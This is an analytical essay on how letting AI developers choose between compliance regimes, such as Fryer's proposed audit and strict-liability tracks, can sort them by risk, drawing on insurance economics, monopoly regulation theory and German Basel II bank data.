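# Adverse selection when regulated AI developers choose their own compliance regime

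## The choice of compliance regime and why it may sort developers by risk

A company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the European Union must show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, but it can choose how. It can follow a code of practice, which sets out in detail what to document, whom to put in charge of risk and how soon to report an accident, or it can use its own methods. The European Commission's text of *Article 53* calls these methods "alternative adequate means of compliance" and requires the Commission to assess them. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, offers the same choice for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The choice became more important on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties. Three weeks later the Office sent its first formal requests for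 information, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Banks, power companies and chemical manufacturers have faced similar choices. A *menu* is a set of two or more compliance regimes from which a firm may choose, and the *default regime* is the set of rules for a firm that opts into nothing. Menus pose a problem because a firm knows things about its own risk that the regulator does not. *Adverse selection* occurs when an option disproportionately attracts the firms whose hidden risk makes them the worst ones to have in it. A menu of compliance regimes could have this effect if dangerous developers choose the regime where they can best hide their risk. It could also help the regulator if safe and dangerous developers choose differently and the regulator can infer their risk from the choice.

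### Results, measures and management

An *outcome standard* sets a result that the firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of requiring models to reach a certain level of robustness to jailbreaking, the use of prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A *prescriptive control* names the measure a firm must take. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a rule requiring chatbots to answer requests for self-harm instructions with information about a crisis hotline.

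Process rules lie between these two. They require a firm to manage its risks systematically, by looking for hazards, planning, checking and revising, but they don't specify the safeguards or the level of safety. One such rule in the EU code requires providers to allocate four responsibilities, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Coglianese and Lazer concluded in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that such rules can work where firms differ widely and their results are hard to monitor. The drawback is that nobody can say precisely what good management is.

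In practice the categories overlap. The EU code also contains prescriptive controls, such as a two-day deadline for reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The Act itself requires an "adequate level" of cybersecurity, which is loosely an outcome standard but sets no numerical threshold. Outcome standards also tend to weaken with use. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that once a regulator issues guidance, its enforcement policy often states or implies that a firm that followed the guidance will only have to correct a failure going forward. A developer that chose an outcome standard for its freedom of method may therefore end up following the guidance as a checklist.

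The discussion of how specific AI regulation should be starts from a framework by Schuett and colleagues, which places requirements on a range from principles ("drive at a reasonable speed") to rules (a limit of 70 miles per hour). In their framework, rules are easier to verify and give more legal certainty, while principles leave more room to invent better safeguards. The right point on the range can differ between requirements and shift over time. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, they advised policymakers to begin mostly with principles, oversee developers closely, build up the regulator's expertise and move towards rules as good practice emerges. Much of their argument depends on the assumption that a regulator can judge a developer's safety practices more easily than it can write them.

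Schuett and colleagues present this trade-off as one for the policymaker to weigh. If the developer chooses the regime instead, the same pros and cons become motives for its choice. A developer with a strong safety team may value the room to innovate, while one with something to hide may value the difficulty of verifying compliance.

### Adverse selection and its relatives

Insurance is the simplest example of adverse selection. Suppose an insurer sells fire cover to bakeries, and every fire costs $10,000. A careful bakery has a 1 per cent chance of a fire each year and a careless one a 5 per cent chance, so their expected losses are $100 and $500. Each baker knows which kind of bakery he runs, but the insurer knows only that the two kinds are equally common. If it charges everyone the average, $300, careless bakeries pay less than their expected loss and careful ones pay three times theirs.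 Once the careful ones leave, the insurer collects $300 per bakery, pays out $500 on average and has to raise its price.

The baker knows the bakery's *type*, but the insurer does not. For a regulated firm, type means its risk or its cost of safety. *Moral hazard* is a separate problem that begins after the sale, as when an insured baker stops cleaning the flue because the insurer cannot see it. Both problems grow with the gap in knowledge, which is wide for AI. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

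The insurer can respond by *screening*, which means designing a menu so that different types choose different options. Suppose it sells full cover for $500 and a $20 policy under which the baker bears the first $8,000 of any fire. For a careful baker, the $20 policy has an expected cost of $100 ($20 plus a 1 per cent chance of losing $8,000), far below the price of full cover. For a careless baker, whose chance of a fire is 5 per cent, the expected cost is $420. That is still $80 less than full cover, but he will buy full cover if he would pay more than $80 to avoid the risk of an $8,000 bill. Each baker's choice then reveals his type, an outcome economists call *separation*.

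If the baker's share of a fire falls to $2,000 and the policy is priced at $80, the careless baker expects to pay $180 instead of $500. Everyone then buys the cheap policy, an outcome called *pooling*. The choice reveals nothing about who is careless, and the insurer loses $320 a year on each careless customer. The two menus have the same form but differ in how much a careless baker expects to pay under the policy meant for careful ones. Fryer formally derives conditions of this sort in a 2026 proposal for two regulatory tracks for AI.

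In *signalling*, the party with private information acts first to reveal it. A careful baker might invite a yearly inspection, which would do him little harm but would ruin a careless rival. An AI developer that opens its unreleased models to outside testers may be signalling low risk in the same way, provided that a riskier developer would lose too much by copying it.

Even a well-designed menu can fail to sort firms by risk, because their choices depend on what observers will infer from them. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) models a certificate for providers that keep humans able to take over from an AI system. In its worked example, a competent provider gains about 0.049 (in the model's units) from the certificate and an impostor would lose about 0.017, so the menu can separate them. But the model also has a stable outcome in which nobody applies. If observers would assume that any applicant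 is an impostor, the competent provider earns 0.017 by applying and 0.05 by staying out.

Hidden information can also work in the insurer's favor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for frontier AI, considers advantageous selection, where worried and risk-averse people buy cover and overconfident people go without. So private knowledge alone does not determine whether the people who buy cover are the riskier or the safer ones.

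### Who joins, and what joining changes

Suppose that developers inside an optional scheme each have two serious incidents a year and developers outside it have five. The members may have had two all along and joined because the scheme required nothing new of them. That would be a *selection effect*, a difference between the firms that join and the firms that do not. Or they may have had five before the scheme brought the number down, which would be a *treatment effect*, a change that joining causes. These figures alone are not enough to distinguish the two effects. They can also make a helpful scheme look harmful. If the scheme cut members' incidents from eight a year to six, members would still have more than the five of developers outside it.

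Adverse selection is a selection effect, while moral hazard is a harmful treatment effect. A regulator that confuses the two will choose the wrong remedy. It might close a regime that attracts bad firms but improves them, or praise one that attracts good firms but does nothing to improve them.

Compulsory rules give cleaner evidence of a regime's effect on firms. Coglianese and Crum cite research that linked state pollution-planning laws to lower toxic emissions, and compulsory food-safety planning to fewer foodborne illnesses. Firms did not volunteer for those rules, so self-selection by firms cannot explain the gains, although the states did choose to pass the laws. Self-selection could explain gains under an optional regime, so an investigator needs members' records from before they joined and data on similar firms that stayed out.

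### Three predictions

Imagine that a regulator offers AI developers an outcome standard and a list of prescriptive controls, and lets each developer pick. Who goes where?

Safe and capable developers may choose the outcome standard because they can meet it cheaply, while a checklist would make them pay for measures less effective than those they already have. Weaker developers may prefer the checklist because it shows them when they have done enough. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that, in general, a firm that implements a prescribed design can be confident that it complies, while performance standards bring uncertainty and greater risk. Schuett and colleagues' belief that frontier developers are best placed to innovate on safety is also consistent with this sorting. If developers do sort this way, the safest firms will be on the outcome track,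 and the regulator can send its inspectors elsewhere. The sorting depends on whether an unsafe developer can cheaply pass for a safe one.

The sorting reverses if a risky developer can escape responsibility for bad results. Results in AI are hard to measure and easy to misreport, so risky developers choose to be judged on results, while safe ones, with less to hide, accept inspection of their controls. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a 2018 analysis of safety rules in hazardous industries, warns that regulators may lack reliable ways to verify that a firm has achieved a required result. It also notes that bankruptcy can cap what a firm pays for the harm it causes. A firm that could not pay at all is *judgment-proof* and has little reason to fear a standard enforced only after an accident. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more broadly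 that as obligations rise with assessed risk, firms gain a reason to reduce their formal exposure instead of their real impact.

This prediction has a weakness, since firms can game checklists as well. Schuett and colleagues warn of a box-ticking attitude under specific rules and cite the Volkswagen diesel scandal as a case of gaming. I think the scandal also shows that firms can game rules about ends, because the National Academies class emission limits as such rules. Volkswagen met the limit in the laboratory with software that recognised the test. A risky AI developer will also look for a measurement it can learn to pass, and it may find one on either track.

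Both predictions assume that risk drives the choice, but size, cost, law or politics could fully explain it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares American states that attach different legal weight to the same voluntary standards. Texas gives developers that comply with a recognised risk-management framework a defence against enforcement, while California makes frontier developers disclose whether and how far they incorporate such standards. Two equally safe companies could therefore choose differently because they worry about legal action in different states. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories of the European code to have less paperwork and more legal certainty, which would appeal to safe and unsafe providers alike. Small firms may lack the staff to run their own risk analysis, and a company that dislikes a law may refuse its code in protest.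 If such reasons explain the choice, the regulator cannot infer a firm's risk from it.

### Why AI is a hard case

Severe harms are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence that a developer is safe. Suppose a safe developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year and a reckless one has a 5 per cent chance. The safe developer has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the reckless one has about a 60 per cent chance. An observer who initially thought a developer equally likely to be safe or reckless would, after ten years without a disaster, raise the probability that it is safe from 50 per cent to only about 60 per cent.

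The tests that should fill the gap are still immature. Schuett and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field was still far from a rigorous science of evaluations. Coglianese and Crum attribute part of the difficulty to AI's range of uses. An AI-assisted car brake can take the standard test for brakes, but a general-purpose model has no comparable single job, and one catalogue of AI risks already has more than a thousand entries. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) analyzes mathematically when a rule can keep out non-compliant providers without excluding compliant ones, given that the regulator sees only a finite sample of results. It warns that a rule may achieve this while tracking the wrong thing, "lending false legitimacy to weak compliance standards".

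Developers may not know how risky they are. An AI developer may train a model and discover abilities that it neither intended nor predicted, as Schuett and colleagues note. A developer that wrongly believes itself safe would choose the outcome standard in good faith, so no penalty for lying would deter it, and its choice would reveal its confidence rather than its risk.

Finally, there are so few developers that even perfect sorting by risk would be barely distinguishable from chance. Schuett and colleagues counted only a handful at the frontier in 2024. If six developers split evenly between two regimes and risk played no part, the three safest would still all choose the outcome track one time in twenty.

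### Four questions for every case

Firms in banking, pollution control, chemicals and nuclear power have a longer record of choosing between compliance regimes than firms in AI, where such arrangements have begun to appear. We can compare these arrangements by asking four questions about each.

- **What was on offer?** The answer has to include the default regime, because an option that looks strict may still be the easiest way out of something stricter.
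- **Who chose what, and why?** Size, cost and legal advantage belong here, since they are the rivals to any explanation by risk.
- **How did their risk compare?** The most useful figures date from before the choice. Fewer accidents among the firms that chose outcome standards would favour the first prediction, and more would favour its opposite. If the difference disappears among firms of similar size and legal position, the choice had little to do with risk.
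- **What did the regulator learn?** A menu can separate firms perfectly and still be useless to a regulator that never looks at who chose which option, or that learns the answer only after the accident.

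## Fryer's 2026 proposal for two regulatory tracks

In *The Economics of Regulating AI*, a March 2026 opinion article for The Wall Street Journal, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer proposed letting AI developers choose between two sets of rules. On track A, a developer opens itself fully to a certified auditor and gets lighter compliance duties in return. On track B, it opens nothing but bears strict liability, meaning it pays for any harm its system causes, whether or not it was careless. The penalties on track B match the cost to society. Track A should place little burden on a safe developer but be ruinous for one with something to hide, so a risky developer would choose track B and the regulator could infer its risk from that choice.

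Fryer thinks existing AI laws are fragmented and may do more harm than good. He reports that companies he works with have dropped hiring algorithms that selected on merit better than people did, because the legal exposure wasn't worth it. This anecdote about hiring software is little evidence about frontier models. His case for a menu rests on the more general problem that developers know more than regulators and act strategically.

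Track B is close to an outcome standard, so Fryer expects risky developers to choose to be judged on results and safe ones to accept inspection. The two-track menu is only a proposal, and the case for it comes from economic theory.

### Hidden costs and hidden effort

The theory began with monopolies. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, asked how a regulator should set prices and subsidies when only the firm knows its costs. In their model, the regulator asks the firm to report its costs and bases the price and subsidy on the report, so that the firm never runs at a loss and never gains by lying.

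This honesty is expensive. Suppose a city buys water from a company whose cost is either $6 or $10 a unit. If the city pays $100 for 10 units, so that even a high-cost company will supply them, a low-cost company makes a $40 profit. Economists call this profit an *information rent*, because the company earns it only by knowing something the city doesn't. Asking the company about its costs won't help, since a low-cost company would claim to be a high-cost one.

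The city can do better by offering two contracts, 10 units for $80 or 5 units for $50. A high-cost company takes the small order and breaks even. A low-cost company makes $20 on either order, so a few extra cents will persuade it to take the large one. The rent falls from $40 to about $20, but the city now gets only 5 units if the company has high costs. In its explanation of the Nobel prize that Myerson shared, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) describes the same trade-off between extracting rent and encouraging efficient output.

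Baron and Myerson treated the firm's costs as fixed. Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, let the firm reduce them by working harder. In their model the firm's cost is C = β − e, where β is its type (how expensive its technology is to run) and e is its manager's effort. The regulator sees C but cannot tell whether a low figure comes from efficient technology or hard work. It offers a menu of contracts, each specifying a lump sum and the share of any cost overrun that the regulator will cover.

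The most efficient firm picks a fixed price, bears every overrun itself and makes the ideal effort to cut costs. Other firms pick contracts that cover part of their overruns, and they make less effort. Every firm except the least efficient earns a rent. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) explains that the regulator could eliminate the rents by reimbursing all costs, but then no manager would try to reduce costs.

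A menu with only two options can work well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites the economist William Rogerson's result that, under particular assumptions about effort and the spread of types, a choice between full reimbursement and a fixed price captures at least three quarters of the benefit of the ideal menu. Some American regulators have offered utilities roughly this choice.

In these models, an efficient monopolist gains by posing as an inefficient one, so the regulator must pay it a rent to be honest. Under Fryer's menu, it is instead the risky AI developer that gains by posing as a safe one, and the regulator relies on an audit to deter it. The safe developer still needs some reward, because it will submit to the audit only if track A leaves it better off than track B.

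The regulator may also lack the power to pay or charge firms as freely as in these models. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, reworked Baron and Myerson's problem without such payments and found conditions under which the best policy is a cap on the firm's price. An AI regulator with few financial tools might also do better with one limit for all firms than with a complex menu of options.

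### What the audit must achieve

The figures in this example are invented and in millions of dollars. Each year a safe developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a harm of 10,000, and a risky developer has a 10 per cent chance. L is the most a developer can pay in damages. If L is 10,000 for both, then on track B the safe developer expects to pay 100 a year and the risky one 1,000.

On track A the audit costs the developer c = 20, and a developer that fails it pays a penalty F. A risky developer fails with probability q = 0.8 and a safe one with probability r = 0.05. Developers on track A owe no damages. This is a simplification, but without some relief nobody would pay for the audit. California's bill SB 813 also links certification to protection from liability.

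A risky developer prefers track B if c + qF is more than 10 per cent of L. A safe developer prefers track A if c + rF is less than 1 per cent of L. The tracks therefore separate the two types only if

(0.10L − c)/q < F < (0.01L − c)/r.

With these figures, the penalty must be between 1,225 and 1,600. At a penalty of 1,400, the safe developer expects to pay 90 on track A and 100 on track B, while the risky one expects to pay 1,140 on track A and 1,000 on track B. The safe developer saves 10 by accepting the audit, and this saving serves as the rent. It falls to zero as the penalty approaches 1,600.

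Now suppose the audit catches only half of the risky developers, so that q = 0.5. The lower bound on the penalty rises to 1,960 while the upper bound stays at 1,600, so no penalty can separate safe developers from risky ones. At a penalty of 1,400, everyone chooses track A. A penalty of 1,800 sorts developers the wrong way, because safe ones expect to pay 110 on track A and leave, while risky ones expect to pay 920 and stay. Track A's lighter rules then apply only to the risky developers, whom the regulator wanted to keep out.

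| Penalty of 1,400 | Safe, track A | Safe, track B | Risky, track A | Risky, track B | Who chooses what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit catches 80%, developers can pay 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 1,140 | 1,000 | Safe A, risky B |
| Audit catches 50%, developers can pay 10,000 | 90 | 100 | 720 | 1,000 | Both A |
| Audit catches 80%, developers can pay 2,000 | 90 | 20 | 1,140 | 200 | Both B |

With a free audit, the scheme works only if the ratio of q to r exceeds the ratio of the risky developer's risk to the safe developer's. Here the risky developer is ten times as dangerous, so the audit must be more than ten times as likely to fail it as to fail the safe one. An audit that costs money must do slightly better. With the other figures unchanged, the scheme stops working if the audit catches fewer than about 61 per cent of risky developers or wrongly fails more than about 6.5 per cent of safe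 ones.

Under the same rule, if the risky developer's chance of causing the harm were 20 per cent, the penalty would have to exceed 2,475, far above what a safe developer will risk. A more dangerous developer stands to lose more on track B, so it will try harder to get into track A. An audit that can screen out moderately risky developers may therefore fail with very risky ones. Tests of AI systems are still immature, so a regulator would also be guessing at q and r when it set the penalty.

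As a partial remedy, the regulator could charge a developer that fails the audit the penalty and also move it to track B, where it owes damages like everyone else. Any penalty between 225 and 1,500 would then separate the types. If the audit caught only half of the risky developers, a penalty between 960 and 1,500 would still separate them from the safe ones. The range improves because a developer that fails the audit loses its exemption from damages, which was the main thing a risky developer hoped to gain on track A.

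### Developers that cannot pay

If developers can pay only 2,000, strict liability loses most of its effect. The risky developer expects to pay 200 a year on track B for harm that costs society 1,000. The safe developer expects to pay 20, the same as the audit alone costs, so any penalty makes track B its better choice. At a penalty of 1,400, both types choose track B, and the regulator learns nothing about their risk. Cutting the penalty doesn't help, because below 225 the risky developer moves to track A while the safe one stays on track B.

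In this example, a penalty can separate safe developers from risky ones only if developers can pay more than 5,000, which is half of the possible harm. The largest technology companies could pay that, but a start-up might not be able to, and a harm a hundred times larger would exceed almost any company's means. If developers differ in wealth, their choice of track partly reveals how much they can pay. A safe start-up that can pay only 2,000 would join the risky developers on track B, and a regulator that treated everyone there as dangerous would misjudge it.

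A developer that expects the state to cover a catastrophe will similarly treat its own liability as smaller than it legally is. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses the term "charity hazard" for the prospect of a government bailout that limits a firm's losses.

A regulator could restore the sorting by paying most of the audit's cost. If the developer's share fell from 20 to 5, a penalty between about 244 and 300 would sort even developers that can pay only 2,000. The regulator would be spending public money to learn which developers are risky, much as the city does in the water example. But a risky developer on track B would still expect to pay only a fifth of the harm it causes, so it would have too little reason to become safer. The regulator would need some other way to restrain the risky developers it had identified.

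Compulsory insurance might give liability more force. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* favours a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, with cover from a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). It would bar "pure captives", insurers that a company owns to insure itself. With 10,000 of cover behind every developer, victims could collect in full. Each developer would then pay a premium, which would reflect its risk only if the insurer could tell safe developers from risky ones. The hidden-information problem therefore remains, though the insurer has a strong reason to work on it because its own money is at stake.

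### Developers that misjudge their own risk

Fryer's menu works best when developers know whether they are risky or safe. A risky developer that believes it is safe will choose track A, and the audit will catch it four times in five. The rest of the time, the developer gets lighter rules and immunity from damages, and neither it nor the regulator knows it is risky.

A developer that thinks it is equally likely to be safe or risky expects to pay 615 on track A, if the penalty is 1,400, and 550 on track B. It therefore chooses track B, although the audit on track A would show whether it is safe, which is what it most needs to know. The regulator then cannot distinguish developers that are honestly uncertain from those that know they are risky.

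Developers and regulators may also disagree about risk after seeing the same evidence. Suppose a developer puts its chance of causing the harm at 1 per cent, the regulator puts it at 10 per cent, and the developer knows that the auditor shares the regulator's view. The developer expects to fail the audit, so it picks track B, as the regulator intended. But it expects to pay damages of only 100, while the regulator expects 1,000. If releasing the model would earn 500, strict liability will not deter the developer from releasing it.

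Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, analyse this disagreement in a model with one developer and two periods. Harm to the public grows with the number of users, and the developer is at least as optimistic about that harm as the regulator. If the developer and regulator held the same beliefs, making the developer pay for all the harm it caused would lead it to make the socially best choices. But a developer that is more optimistic than the regulator underestimates what it will owe and releases too much.

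Charging in advance for expected harm doesn't solve the problem either. The right charge would be higher for more optimistic developers, to correct for their optimism. But the regulator cannot see what a developer believes, so every developer would pretend to be worried. A single tax rate would suit the average belief and generally miss the best outcome.

The remedy that Guerreiro and colleagues propose has two stages:

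1. The regulator decides whether the expected benefits of a model exceed its expected harms to everyone. If they do, it allows full release. Otherwise it limits the developer to a beta test, a trial with a restricted number of users.
2. Once the results are in, the regulator applies the same comparison again and either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the model.

The best size for the trial depends on how quickly information accumulates. In the model, a trial with μ users has a (μ/κ)^α chance of revealing the risks, where κ is the number of users needed to make this certain and α is less than 1. If κ were a million and α were 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users would have a 10 per cent chance of revealing the risks, and one with 250,000 users would have a 50 per cent chance. Each additional user adds less information than the last but exposes the public to just as much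 harm, so the regulator expands the trial until the value of the information from one more user equals the added harm.

The regulator sets the same limit whatever the developer believes. Guerreiro and colleagues prove that this policy achieves the social optimum in their main model. It still works when developers cannot pay for more harm than they earn in sales, whereas liability after the event fails in that case. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of a developer choosing to run such a trial.

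The proof depends on using the regulator's beliefs to judge what is good for society. If the optimistic developer is right and the regulator wrong, the same policy will delay or block useful models. The proof also assumes that the developer can withdraw a model after the trial. A developer cannot do this once it has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. When release is irreversible, the policy reduces to a single decision to allow or forbid the model.

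Guerreiro and colleagues use the trial to produce information that neither side had before, not to sort developers by type. Fryer's menu is meant to extract information that the developer already has. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators and the two sides broadly agree about risk. Fryer's proposal also works best under those conditions, provided that developers can pay.

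### Conduct after the choice

A developer's risk can change after it chooses a track. Suppose a safe developer spends 50 a year on safeguards and would become as dangerous as the risky one without them. On track B, dropping the safeguards would save 50 and add 900 to its expected damages, so it keeps them if it can pay in full. On track A, it owes no damages. If an annual audit tests the current system, dropping the safeguards adds 1,050 to the expected penalty. If the audit happens only on entry, the developer can drop them afterwards without penalty. This is moral hazard, which even a perfectly accurate entry test cannot prevent.

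A related problem is that developers can prepare for the audit. A risky developer that could make itself look safe for a week by spending 100 would expect to pay 190 on track A, against 1,000 on track B, so it would choose track A. Banks that calculate their own risk under the Basel II rules have a similar reason to look safer than they are. Surprise audits would help, as would audits of the systems that customers actually use.

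Developers can also try to influence the auditor. In the example, a guaranteed pass is worth up to 980 to a risky developer, nearly fifty times the cost of the audit. Tirole and Laffont studied the same danger with a regulatory agency instead of an auditor. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains, the more rent a firm can protect by keeping its type secret, the more it will offer the agency to stay quiet. One remedy is to reduce what the firm gains from secrecy, which is another argument for making an AI developer that fails the audit liable for damages as well.

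A risky developer that chooses track B has identified itself, and the regulator will be tempted to watch it more closely. Laffont and Tirole showed that firms expect this and become reluctant to reveal their type, a problem known as the *ratchet effect*. In their two-period model, no first-period menu will get every type of firm to reveal itself if the regulator can't commit to how it will act in the second period.

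In the AI example, suppose that choosing track B brings extra scrutiny that costs a developer 200. The risky developer now expects to lose 1,200 on track B and only 1,140 on track A, so it joins the safe developers on track A. The regulator could prevent this by announcing the scrutiny beforehand and raising the penalty above 1,475. It cannot promise no extra scrutiny on track B, set the penalty accordingly and then break the promise, because developers will remember when they next choose.

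If Fryer's proposal works as intended, the most dangerous developers will choose the track without inspections. This is tolerable if they can pay for any harm they cause and judge their risk correctly, since they then have good reason to be careful. But if a catastrophe could cause more harm than any company can pay for, these are the developers the regulator would most want to inspect.

### An auction for the safest models

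A regulator can also attract developers by offering a prize. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024; revised in 2026 as *Advancing Regulation in Artificial Intelligence*) proposes a contest in which the regulator sets a minimum compliance score and bars any model that falls below it. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and gives the higher scorer in each pair a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Economists call this an *all-pay auction*, because the losers cannot recover what they spent trying to win.

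Suppose, as an invented example, that reaching the minimum score costs 50 and a developer would earn 47 from releasing its model. With only a minimum standard, it would lose 3, so it stays out of the market. Suppose the regulator then adds a bonus that this developer values at 20, while its rivals are equally likely to value it at any amount from 0 to 40. Under the formula that Bornstein and colleagues derive, the developer should spend 55, which takes it above the minimum score and gives it an even chance of winning the bonus. It then expects to receive 57, a gain of 2, so it enters the market.

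Bornstein and colleagues calculate that the auction raises participation by up to about 15 per cent and compliance spending by up to about 20 per cent, compared with a plain minimum standard. These figures rest on distributions they chose for how much developers value release and the bonus, not on observations of developers. The gain in participation disappears when the minimum is very cheap to meet, because everyone joins anyway, or very expensive, because nobody does.

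The law they model requires every developer to submit its AI system before release, so a developer that doesn't participate doesn't release anything. A 15 per cent rise in participation therefore means more systems on the market rather than more developers accepting oversight. It makes the public safer only if the minimum score is high enough.

The auction also requires a score that rises with spending on safety. Bornstein and colleagues tested this assumption with image classifiers that predict a person's gender. As they raised the share of under-represented racial groups in the training data from 5 to 50 per cent, a measure of unequal error rates fell from 22.55 to 9.38, so buying more balanced data made these classifiers fairer. The experiment offers no evidence that a developer can reduce the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon in the same steady way, or that a regulator could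 score the result.

The auction sorts developers by how much they value release and the bonus, not by risk. In the auction model, every developer pays the same price for a given level of compliance and only these valuations are private, so the winner is the developer that wanted the bonus more. If the score is sound, the winner's AI model is more compliant, and the regulator may be content with that. But a high bid does not show whether the developer was safe to begin with, which is what Fryer's menu is designed to reveal.

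## Basel II: banks that chose to model their own risk

Banks can choose between two ways of measuring the risk of their loans, and the choice affects how much *capital* they need. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners rather than from depositors and other lenders. The owners bear losses first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before it fails. Banks often want less capital than would be best for society, because deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout make borrowed money cheap.

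The Basel Committee's international standards for bank supervisors tie a bank's minimum capital to its risk. Basel II, the version that Germany introduced in 2007, let banks choose how to measure that risk. Under the *standardised approach*, the rules give each kind of loan a fixed risk weight. Under the *internal ratings-based approach*, which requires a supervisor's explicit approval, the weight depends on the bank's own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default within a year.

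The standardised approach resembles a prescriptive control. Under the internal approach, the bank can choose its method, as it could under an outcome standard, but it also produces the measurement that determines its obligations. AI developers that test their own models are in a similar position.

### One loan under both approaches

Suppose a bank lends €100 without collateral to an unrated company. Under the standardised approach, the loan's risk weight is 100 per cent and the basic capital requirement is 8 per cent of the weighted amount, so the bank needs €8 of capital. Under the internal approach, the requirement depends on the bank's estimate of how likely the company is to default. *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a copy of an annex to Basel II, lists the weights for a loan of two and a half years, assuming that the bank loses 45 per cent of the loan if the borrower defaults.

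| Bank's estimate of the chance of default | Risk weight | Capital for a €100 loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 19.65% | €1.57 |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | €2.37 |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | €5.57 |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | €7.39 |
| 5.00% | 149.86% | €11.99 |
| None (standardised approach) | 100% | €8.00 |

If the bank halves its estimate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, it needs €1.82 less capital, a cut of about a quarter. A newer table in the Basel Committee's *CRE99 Application guidance* assumes a loss of 40 per cent after a default. In that table, the same halving reduces the capital from €6.56 to €4.95, again by about a quarter.

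The internal approach requires less capital than the fixed weight for borrowers with an estimated chance of default below about 1.3 per cent, and more for riskier borrowers. Cutting an estimate of 0.10 per cent by 0.05 percentage points saves 80 cents of capital, while the same cut to an estimate of 1 per cent saves only about 15 cents. A bank that wants to understate risk therefore saves the most capital by lowering its estimates for borrowers who are already safe.

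### Which banks joined

The best evidence on both the choice and its effects comes from Germany. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines individual corporate loans there. The article's full manuscript (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 banks. Only 45 opted for the internal approach, but they made about half of the loans in the sample.

In 2006, just before the reform, the 45 banks had average assets of €133 billion, compared with €1.3 billion for the banks that stayed with fixed weights. They also had less equity relative to their assets, 4.2 per cent against 6.4 per cent, although the two groups earned about the same return on assets.

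Costs can explain much of this pattern. A bank needed an elaborate risk-management system before it could join, and some banks maintain more than 100 risk models. Suppose joining reduces a bank's required capital by 1 per cent of its assets, roughly what Behn and colleagues calculate for loans under the internal approach. If each euro of capital costs 5 cents a year more than a euro of deposits, the average joiner would save about €66 million a year. The average bank that stayed out would save about €650,000, which might not pay for the models. The Basel Committee also set the internal weights slightly lower on average to compensate banks for the expense.

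The gain was largest for banks with many low-risk corporate borrowers, whose risk weights fell furthest below 100 per cent. Banks short of capital had another reason to join. The 45 banks' lower equity fits this motive, but it may instead reflect their size, since large banks often have less equity than small ones. A test for adverse selection would need to show whether the joiners had riskier borrowers than the other banks before the reform, and Behn and colleagues' results cannot show this because they compare default estimates only within the 45 banks.

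Supervisors tried to stop banks from selecting only the loans that would benefit. A bank adopting the internal approach had to submit a plan for moving nearly all its portfolios to it, normally within five years. The bank could not pick out individual loans or move a portfolio back. It also had to show that it had used each model internally for at least three years. The Basel Committee's current rules also forbid banks from assigning borrowers to whichever rating system gives the lowest capital requirement.

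### The same borrower under two regimes

Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of the 45 banks had some loans under the internal approach and others still under fixed weights. The banks estimated the chance of default for both groups, but the estimate affected required capital only for loans under the internal approach.

Behn and colleagues used this staggered introduction to separate the effect of the regime from the characteristics of the banks that chose it. Suppose a machinery company borrows from two banks in the same year, one that has moved the loan to the internal approach and one that is still waiting for approval. Both banks estimate the chance that the company will default, so their estimates should be similar. If the first bank's estimates are consistently lower across many companies, the likely reason is that it benefits from low estimates.

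The data came from the German central bank's register of loans worth at least €1.5 million. They covered 2008 to 2012 and contained 237,985 yearly observations of loans under the internal approach, plus 59,000 of loans that the same banks still held under fixed weights.

| Average for the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Loans still under fixed weights | Loans under the internal approach |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
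| Actual default rate | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| Risk weight under the internal formula | 59.0% | 49.0% |
| Loss rate | 0.49% | 0.51% |
| Interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

The banks overestimated defaults where their estimates did not affect capital and underestimated them where a low estimate saved money. They underestimated these defaults in every year of the sample, through a downturn and a recovery, so a single bad year does not explain the pattern.

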